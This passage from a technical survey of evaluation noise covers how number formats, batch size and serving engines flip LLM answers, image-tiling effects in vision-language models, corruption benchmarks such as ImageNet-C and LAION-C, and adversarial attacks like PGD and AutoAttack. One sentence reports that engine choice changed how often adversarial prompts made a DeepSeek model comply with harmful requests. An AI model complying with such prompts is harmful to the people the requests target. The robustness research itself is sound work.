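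In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two bfloat16 runs on the same question produced identical text until the next word could be "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the answers diverged from there. The first run's probabilities correspond to a score difference of ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32, so the two scores were probably one rounding step apart in the first run and tied in the second.

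Such a split can change the final answer. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With prefix caching off, Qwen3 4B gave the correct answer, 26, in all three runs. With caching on, the text was identical for the first 46% of its characters. Then the model added one word while restating a sentence, and the calculation that followed gave 13. Other problems went from wrong to right, so accuracy over the whole test set changed by only 0.02 points.

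In Rane's tests, 70% of such flips occurred in the 10% of answers with the narrowest leads. But answer length predicted flips almost as well as the leads did, because a longer answer has more places where a near-tie can occur.

### Number format, batch size and hardware

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, should be especially exposed to pipeline noise. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for one reasoning model and one ordinary model.

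| Model and test | bfloat16 | FP16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| The same model, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary), AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| The same model, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 9.15 is partly due to the small size of AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems worth 3.33 points each, compared with 500 problems in MATH500. If the problems in both sets were equally unstable, the spread on AIME'24 would be about √(500/30) ≈ 4 times that on MATH500, or a little over 4 points. Harder problems and longer answers presumably account for the rest.

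The text varied far more than the accuracy. In bfloat16, over 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed in at least one place between configurations, compared with 2.2% in 32 bits. On AIME'24, the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16, versus 211 for the ordinary Qwen model.

Smaller batches and more GPUs tended to make the probability of the top token vary more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors accumulate, but they did not test this explanation.

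They also tried random sampling, in which the program draws each token according to its probability, and averaged the accuracy over repeated runs. The evidence from these runs is weaker. With 64 runs per problem on AIME'24, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied more between configurations in 32 bits (0.74 points) than in bfloat16 (0.37), so most of that spread is probably sampling noise.

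Calculating everything in 32 bits takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues wrote LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than in full 32-bit operation.

Another remedy is to fix the order of addition without changing the number format. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving engines, has a "batch-invariant" mode, whose kernels add in the same order regardless of how many requests share the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel ones. Rane used this mode to find the cause of the flips. With the normal kernels, seven speed-ups that should leave greedy answers unchanged, including prefix caching, each flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of 3,380 graded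 answers, and reordering the requests flipped 1.72%. In batch-invariant mode, none of these changes altered a single token. The order of addition therefore caused all of those flips, at least for this model, engine version and GPU.

Lower precision is a separate source of noise, and batch-invariant kernels did not remove it. Storing the model's key-value cache in 8 bits flipped 3.36% of answers with the normal kernels and 3.91% with the batch-invariant ones. Using the batch-invariant kernels slowed generation by about 4%.

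### Five engines and their defaults

Switching engines changes the kernels and can also change the prompt and the rule for picking tokens. Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) against Hugging Face's Transformers library. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on one type of GPU, in FP16, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that every engine received the same prompt.

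The 16.6-point spread comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K. Pape and colleagues looked for the causes by switching off one engine feature at a time and repeating the test. The table shows two models' GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 84.23 | 78.47 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 78.32 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 78.24 |
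| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 73.54 |
| LMDeploy without added start token | not applicable | 78.24 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 61.87 |
| Ollama without added start token | 82.64 | 69.22 |
| Ollama without repetition penalty | 75.97 | 73.54 |

The start token is a special marker for the beginning of a text. Ollama added one before the prompt even in "raw" mode, which should leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy added one for the DeepSeek model. Removing it restored LMDeploy to the level of the other engines and closed most of Ollama's gap for Llama.

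The repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. The usual method divides positive scores by the penalty, and Ollama's default is 1.1, so a score of 22 drops to 20. This drop of 2 is about 60 times the average largest change that Wu and Xu measured when they switched from 32-bit to FP16. The penalty is also poorly suited to arithmetic, because a correct solution has to repeat the same numbers. For the DeepSeek model, removing the penalty recovered 11.67 points.

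Pape and colleagues tested the two corrections one at a time. For that model the gains add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point gap between Ollama and the reference, so the effects evidently overlap. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with both corrections in place. The other engines give an idea of the effect of rounding alone on this test. With LMDeploy's start token removed, the reference and all engines except Ollama score between 78.24% and 78.47%, a difference of three problems out of 1,319. As with the image detectors, the large losses come from software that computes something different, and rounding has little effect on the average.

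That doesn't hold for every benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, scores differed between engines by 3.45 to 8.59 points, depending on the model. Qwen3 30B scored 45.45% with both Transformers and Ollama but 40.15% with vLLM, so Ollama's defaults can't explain that gap. Some of the numerical causes are quite small, and no numerical setting consistently raised or lowered scores. When two tokens have exactly the same score, for example, the reference takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's parallel search can take either. Making LMDeploy follow the reference lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions, and raised its GSM8K score by less than 0.1. Turning off prefix caching raised the same model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp.

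Safety behaviour also varied between engines. The share of adversarial prompts that got the DeepSeek model to comply with a harmful request differed by 8.9 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust. Pape and colleagues tested features one at a time only on GSM8K and GPQA, so it is unclear whether defaults or rounding caused the difference in the DeepSeek model.

Some differences between engines are plain bugs. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied 90 reported errors in vLLM and SGLang that made answers worse without causing a crash or a warning. They classed about 19.4% as purely numerical and traced the rest to mistakes in the engine, the model code or the kernels. In one case, vLLM restricted every layer of Gemma 3 to nearby text, when it should have restricted only five layers in six. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and the developers took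 three months to find the cause. Users report what they notice, so small numerical changes are probably underrepresented in these reports.

Gu and colleagues distinguish bugs from rounding by comparing a suspect engine's intermediate results with a trusted engine's. They divide the suspect engine's deviation by the trusted engine's own gap between low-precision and 32-bit results. The ratios were below 1.5 for correct components and ranged from 3.1 to 1,093 for faulty ones.

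### Which changes can engineers predict?

There are too many combinations of model, engine and hardware to test them all, so Vitale (2026), in *DriftBench*, tried to predict the flips from a subset. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer changes between right and wrong or, for safety prompts, between safe and unsafe. The benchmark covers five models, four GPU types, three engines and three number formats, for 180 possible combinations. Vitale tested 105 configurations and collected 236,985 answers.

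The average flip rate was 16.74% on mathematics, 7.97% on safety prompts, 1.55% on long documents and 0.09% on code. The figure for code does not seem to hold generally. In Rane's tests, reordering the requests alone flipped 0.4% to 1.4% of the answers on two programming benchmarks, and 8-bit formats flipped 2.6% to 4.9%. The difference may be partly because few answers can flip on a benchmark where a model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing.

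Vitale left out the data for one GPU type, number format, engine or model, fitted a statistical model to the rest and predicted the flip rates in the omitted data. R² measures how much of the variation in flip rates the predictions capture. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Left out | R² |
|---|---|
| GPU type (B200) | 0.909 |
| Number format (4-bit) | 0.763 |
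| Engine (SGLang) | 0.479 |
| Model (Qwen-2.5-7B) | 0.118 |

Vitale concludes that engineers can predict the effect of new hardware or a new number format from earlier measurements, but have to measure again after changing the engine or the model. The B200 was easy to predict because the choice of GPU hardly affected the flip rates in this data. The type of GPU contributed less than 0.3% of the predictive weight, while the kind of task and the engine contributed most of it. A chip that behaved differently might be harder to predict. Each figure also rests on a single left-out case. A low average for a type of change does not guarantee few flips in a particular upgrade. Moving one model to a new GPU and an 8-bit format, for example, flipped 23.85% of the safety prompts.

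### Tiling in vision-language models

Differences in image decoding and resizing, as well as in text serving, can affect how a vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Many recent models also adapt their processing to the size of the picture, which is a further source of instability.

Suppose a model rounds each side of a picture to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels, with halves rounded up, and makes one visual token from each 28-by-28 square. A picture 644 pixels wide and 433 high becomes 23 by 15 squares, or 345 tokens. With one more row of pixels, it becomes 23 by 16 squares, or 368 tokens, and most squares cover a slightly different part of the scene. Other models cut large pictures into tiles, process each tile separately and choose the number of tiles from the picture's dimensions, so a single pixel can change the layout in those models too.

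Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, tested whether such thresholds matter. They made two pairs of pictures from each source picture, with a one-pixel difference in height or width within each pair. In one pair, the sizes fell on opposite sides of a threshold, so the model used a different layout for each picture. In the control pair, both sizes were near the threshold but on the same side, so the layout stayed the same. They asked the model the same question about all four pictures and counted how often it answered correctly for only one picture in a pair.

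The flip rate was 5.59 points higher for pairs that crossed a threshold than for controls, averaged over seven models and four question sets. The excess was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set and zero in the other. It was largest for scanned documents (7.32 points) and smallest for general questions about photographs (3.84). The two InternVL models had far fewer pictures than the rest, as few as 22 in one set, and one of them had the highest excess of any model. Excluding both lowers the average only modestly, to 4.92 points.

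Crossing a threshold changes both the pixels and the layout, so Lin and colleagues tested the two changes separately in four of the models. They processed the same picture with both layouts, and both pictures with the same layout. Changing only the layout caused 3.56 to 7.93 points more correctness flips than changing only the picture. The layout-only change is pipeline noise in the strict sense, because the source picture stays the same.

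In one example, a one-pixel difference in height made MiniCPM-V-4.5 use two tiles instead of four, and its answer changed from the correct "24" to "1". The model could still transcribe "24" from the two-tile version when told where to look. Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors caused by a change of layout. In 59.3% of them, the model could transcribe the relevant text completely from the same visual tokens that had led to the wrong answer. Asking it to check its answer corrected only 18.5% of these cases. Pointing it to the relevant field or place, which human annotators had marked, brought the total to 36.5%. Having it transcribe or describe the picture before answering brought the total to 82.6%, though some of those prompts also named the field to look for. Correcting most of the remaining errors required reference values or annotations, which a deployed system wouldn't have, to help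 select the right parts of the model's own transcriptions.

Using the same layout for both pictures reduced the flips in all four models, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. The finer layout also raised accuracy in three of them, by 0.7 to 3.0 points, but required 24% to 44% more visual tokens in those models. In the fourth, Qwen3-VL-8B, both the coarser and the finer layout slightly lowered accuracy.

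## Natural corruptions as a test

Most tests of natural corruption follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by running fixed algorithms over the ImageNet validation pictures.

### Building ImageNet-C and scoring a model

ImageNet-C has fifteen types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
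| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most natural corruptions imitate the effects of a physical cause. Shot noise, for example, comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Pixelation and JPEG compression can also arise in the software that handles a picture, so they can count as deployment-pipeline noise too.

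Each of the fifteen corruption types has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted copies of each of the 50,000 images, or 3.75 million files. The algorithms are partly random, so the fog differs from image to image, but every model is tested on the same files. These are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even an image with only added noise has slight compression damage, and its pixel values still depend a little on the decoder. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the fifteen corruptions and supply four others, including speckle noise and spatter, for use during development.

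The score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With E(f, s, c) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. Here is the calculation for motion blur with invented error rates, in percent:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
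|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 70 | 250 |
| AlexNet | 54 | 66 | 78 | 88 | 94 | 380 |

The corruption error is 250/380, or 65.8%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over all fifteen corruption types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

A model can lower its mCE simply by becoming more accurate on undamaged pictures. To measure the decline itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error rate at every severity:

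Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

If the clean error rates in the example are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (250 − 120)/(380 − 220), or 81.3%. The model makes about a third fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops only about a fifth less than AlexNet's.

ResNet-50's actual mCE is 76.7%, and its mean relative error is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. The relative measure penalizes accurate models, though, because their accuracy has further to fall. AlexNet gets 56.5% of clean pictures right and ResNet-50 gets 76.1%, so a corruption that reduced both accuracies to zero would give ResNet-50 a relative error of 76.1/56.5, or 135%. Some later networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101,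 a larger relative of ResNet, has an mCE of 62.2% and a mean relative error of 80.1%.

### Counting flips on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's answer stays the same under very small changes. Each validation picture starts a sequence of more than 30 frames, and in most sequences each frame slightly alters the one before, for example by sliding the picture one pixel to the side. There are ten types of change. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

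FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

where i runs over the sequences and j from 2 to n. The bracket counts 1 if the label differs from the previous frame's and 0 otherwise. A 31-frame sequence in which the label changes three times has a flip probability of 3/30, or 10%. In the noise sequences the frames don't build on one another, so the comparison is with the clean first frame instead.

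ResNet-18's label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture's scale changed gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide this probability by AlexNet's to get the flip rate. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0% therefore means that it flipped a little over half as often as AlexNet, not that 58% of its labels changed. The flip rate also ignores the true label, so a network that gave every picture the same wrong answer would get a perfect score of zero.

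Stability and accuracy under corruption can move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, made the convolutional network VGG-19 more robust on ImageNet-C but less robust on ImageNet-P.

### Do simulated corruptions predict real changes?

A low mCE shows that a model makes few errors, on average, under corruptions like the fifteen simulated ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all fifteen equally, so glass blur counts as much as JPEG compression. Averaging also obscures a model's weaknesses on particular corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption error, for example, ranges from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur.

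Whether the score says anything about pictures that nobody has altered is a harder question. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One of these was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Models do worse on it, but more accurate models do better on both sets, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of clean accuracy. They define effective robustness as

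ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β is the accuracy expected of an ordinary model on the changed test, given the same acc₁. The estimate of β comes from 78 models trained without any special robustness method. If ordinary models that score 76% on ImageNet score 64% on the changed test, a model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the changed test has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

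Among the other models, effective robustness to simulated corruptions was weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new photographs better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on those corruptions improved little on the new photographs, so the correlation is probably not causal. Training on much more varied data was the only approach that helped on several of the natural test sets, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

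In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied with a more direct comparison. They collected 1,000 pictures from Flickr by searching for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these pictures: larger models, added attention layers, pretraining on more data, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures). This is good evidence for blur, but blur accounts for only four of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, and with 1,000 pictures each model's accuracy has a margin of error of up to 3 percentage points.

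They also tested changes unrelated to image quality. One set, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Combining two augmentation methods reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while error on ordinary photographs of the same categories stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for this combination, so the two groups agree that synthetic alterations can help with some real changes.

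No method helped much when the location changed. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on North American shop fronts had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from the same region, 28.6% on pictures taken with an older camera system, and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best augmentation method reduced the error rate on the French pictures only to 55.4%.

These results are easier to reconcile than the two papers suggest. The ImageNetV2 photographs show different objects and scenes, not noisier or blurrier copies of the old ones, so there is little reason to expect robustness to noise and blur to help. ImageNet-C still works as a measure of how well a model handles degraded pictures, at least for blur, but not as a measure of how well it will do on new kinds of pictures.

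### Why strong models became hard to tell apart

ImageNet-C was meant to test models on damage they had not seen in training. That worked while models learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many newer ones learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the corruptions and related terms. They easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures that look like those in ImageNet-C. A high score may therefore reflect exposure to the damage in training. Strong models also now score similarly and lose little accuracy even at high severity, so ImageNet-C no longer separates them well.

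LAION-C replaces the fifteen corruptions with six artificial distortions that are unlikely to be common on the web. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet pictures and reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could do it too. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the students and two of the 58 vision models, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would give 6.25%.

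| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA giant | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other photographs of similar colour replace small tiles | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines: short strokes redraw the picture | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Glitched: regions and colour channels shift sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
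| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the picture | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the picture | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

LAION-C does spread the models' scores out. EVA giant, a large vision transformer, leads this ResNet-50 by 8.6 points on uncorrupted ImageNet images and by 47.6 points on LAION-C. Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o, which scored 54.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%. Both have long been superseded.

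Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. But the "best person" score in the last row, 55.2%, averages the top scores of several people, because each student saw only two of the distortions. The models' lead also comes entirely from the last three distortions, since the best people and the best models are about level on the first three. At the highest level, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think models can still answer correctly there by using what remains of the background, in which case the score measures something other than object recognition.

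The models also made different mistakes from the students. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Comparing models with people mostly gave values between 0.15 and 0.45.

Training on a distortion can greatly improve a model's accuracy on it, but how much such exposure contributes to high ImageNet-C scores remains uncertain. Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer further on 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions, and its accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Parmar and colleagues used for resized faces, but with a different network to extract the features. The distance from LAION's pictures was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. However, stronger distortions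 would also increase the distance, even if they were not new to the models.

Exposure does not seem to be the whole explanation, because models that perform well on familiar damage mostly perform well on unfamiliar damage too. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both. Measuring the effect of exposure directly would require training the same network on web pictures with and without the damaged ones.

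### Mild distortions in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures now have their own corruption tests. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered pictures in 49 ways. Forty-two of the alterations have low, middle and high settings, and the other seven, such as mirroring, are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. They tested eleven open-weight models from four families, and their main averages cover the nine that answer without reasoning first.

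The questions came from MMBench, a broad test of visual perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions. Removing the pictures lowered the models' scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench shows the effect of damaged pictures more clearly. MMBench is also the larger sample, with 869 questions. Saxena and colleagues report 532 for MMMU-Pro, but some of the published scores are impossible with that number. For instance, no whole number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to 31.5%, but 102 out of 324 does, and 324 fits the other baseline scores too.

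Mild spatial distortions often reduced accuracy more than strong noise or colour changes did. Low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points on average. The table gives the MMBench accuracy drops for two of the families.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 7.11 |
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 30.56 |
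| Elastic stretching | 0.78 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 26.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 13.36 |
| Solarisation | 5.47 | 9.03 | 6.88 | 12.93 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 12.39 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

These figures support a narrower claim. Mild glass blur does far more harm than strong JPEG compression. But mild upsampling, stretching and zoom blur all do less harm than strong shot noise in both families, and mild glass blur does too for InternVL3.5. Across all nine models, 304 of the 378 low-severity results were within one point of clean accuracy or above it. The spatial distortions do the most harm at high severity, but severity levels are hard to compare between alterations because each has its own scale.

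The severity scale for glass blur may even run backwards. Programs usually imitate frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels and smoothing the result. Saxena and colleagues list only one setting, the amount of smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the swapping stays the same, more smoothing partly hides it, and the "low" version is the harshest. The drops shrink steadily from low to high in both families, as expected if the scale is reversed.

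Enlarging a picture sixfold removes no detail, so the loss of about 30 points from upsampling suggests that something else changed. The settings list only the scale factor. If the program cropped the enlarged picture to its old size, only a thirty-sixth of the scene would remain. If it didn't, the larger size may have changed how the model divided the picture into tiles or tokens. Lin and colleagues found that such a change can flip answers even when the picture itself stays the same, so part of the loss could be pipeline noise. The order in which a tester corrupts and resizes a picture matters for the same reason.

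### Are patches to blame?

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the weakness arises because vision transformers divide an image into patches. Swapping, stretching or blending neighbouring pixels gives a patch contents unlike those in the training data. Noise, compression and brightness changes leave the local arrangement of pixels intact, so they should harm performance less. Saxena and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, but some of the published results bear on it.

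ResNet-50 has similar trouble, though it doesn't use patches. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, its two highest corruption errors were for glass blur (89%) and elastic stretching (85%). These figures are relative to AlexNet's errors, so they show where ResNet-50 improved least, rather than which corruptions were hardest. Both networks are convolutional, so patches can't explain why the improvement was smallest on these two.

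Some changes that leave every pixel in place also do a lot of damage. Solarisation, which inverts the pixels above a brightness threshold, is the most harmful low-severity alteration in the table after glass blur. Inverting all the colours lowered the nine models' scores by 10.1 points on average, nearly as much as turning the picture upside down (10.3). Part of that drop may come from the answer key, which stays the same even when inversion changes the right answer to a question about colour. The same applies to flipped pictures and questions about position. Strong shot noise, which should be fairly harmless under the hypothesis, lowered scores by between 5 and 13 points depending on the family.

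The patch explanation could still account for part of the harm from glass blur and stretching, but the benchmark can't show how much, because it includes no comparable models without patches. It also measures only the final answer, and a model can lose information after the vision encoder, the part that reads the picture. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output for undamaged photographs of dogs. With the encoder of LLaVA-NEXT, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, the classifier named the breed correctly in 90.4% of cases, while the model's own written answers were correct in only 31.0%. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled breeds, but its accuracy shows that the encoder's output contained the information needed to identify them. Running the same experiment on pictures with glass blur would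 show whether the encoder loses the object or the rest of the model fails to use the encoder's output.

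## Adversarial perturbations as a test

In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the most harmful change to each picture within a size limit. A picture counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer for every change the search tries. The share of correct pictures is the model's robust accuracy, or adversarial accuracy. Unlike ImageNet-C, the test needs a new search for every model.

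The limit is usually on the norm of the change, a single number for its overall size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet is 4/255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 150,528 values by up to four brightness levels. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. Most tests also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights.

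### From one gradient step to many

Attackers work with the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability. Its gradient shows how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. As a formula, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where ε is the limit and the sign gives the direction in which each pixel value moves. If the loss rose at a constant rate, no attack could do better. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute it after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe as the most popular white-box attack. For an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

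x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

Here η is the step size, and the projection P clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range.

Take an invented picture with only two pixel values, a limit of 8 levels and a model with two categories. Let u and v be the changes to the two values, and suppose the true category leads the other by

lead = 15 − 2u − 3v + v²/2

The label is right as long as the lead is positive, and the loss rises as the lead falls. At the start, raising either value reduces the lead, so the one-step attack goes straight to u = 8, v = 8. The lead there is 7, and the attack has failed. PGD with steps of 2 does better:

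| Step | u | v | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | −5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | −5 |

After step 2, v is past 3, the value at which it does the most harm, so the sign of its gradient reverses. The label changes at step 3. At step 5, u would reach 10, but the projection returns it to 8.

With a fixed step, PGD still misses the worst point because v jumps between 2 and 4, skipping 3, where the lead would be −5.5. If the original lead had been 20.25, the fixed-step attack would have reduced it to only 0.25 and failed, while halving the step would have reduced it to −0.25 and succeeded.

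### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but an attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can greatly overstate it. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the label, so certificates give a lower bound. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit network with certificates for 93.32% of the test pictures. Their attacks left 93.96% correct, so the true figure lies between the two. Such a narrow range is unusual, and certificates depend on software that can be wrong. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

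Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes, without using gradients, and keeps those that make the model's scores worse.

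The two PGD versions differ in their loss. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which can fail because of rounding. Suppose the correct category scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but softmax now gives the correct category a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the correct category's lead over the next-highest score by the distance between the first and third scores. This ratio is 4/8 before the multiplication and 400/800 after it, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss.

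In this kind of failure, which researchers call gradient masking, the model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 0% under the other. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models without random components and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. For 13, the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

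Running an attack with no limit on the perturbation size can expose some of these failures. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a small convolutional network kept 16% accuracy under one multi-step attack with no effective limit, which shows that the attack was failing.

For networks with ordinary adversarial training, the choice of attack matters less. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for four such ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 pictures, in percent:

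| Network | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

PGD alone overstates robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points here. Reducing the computation used in the evaluation can introduce an even smaller error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100, fewer attacks and a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point too high.

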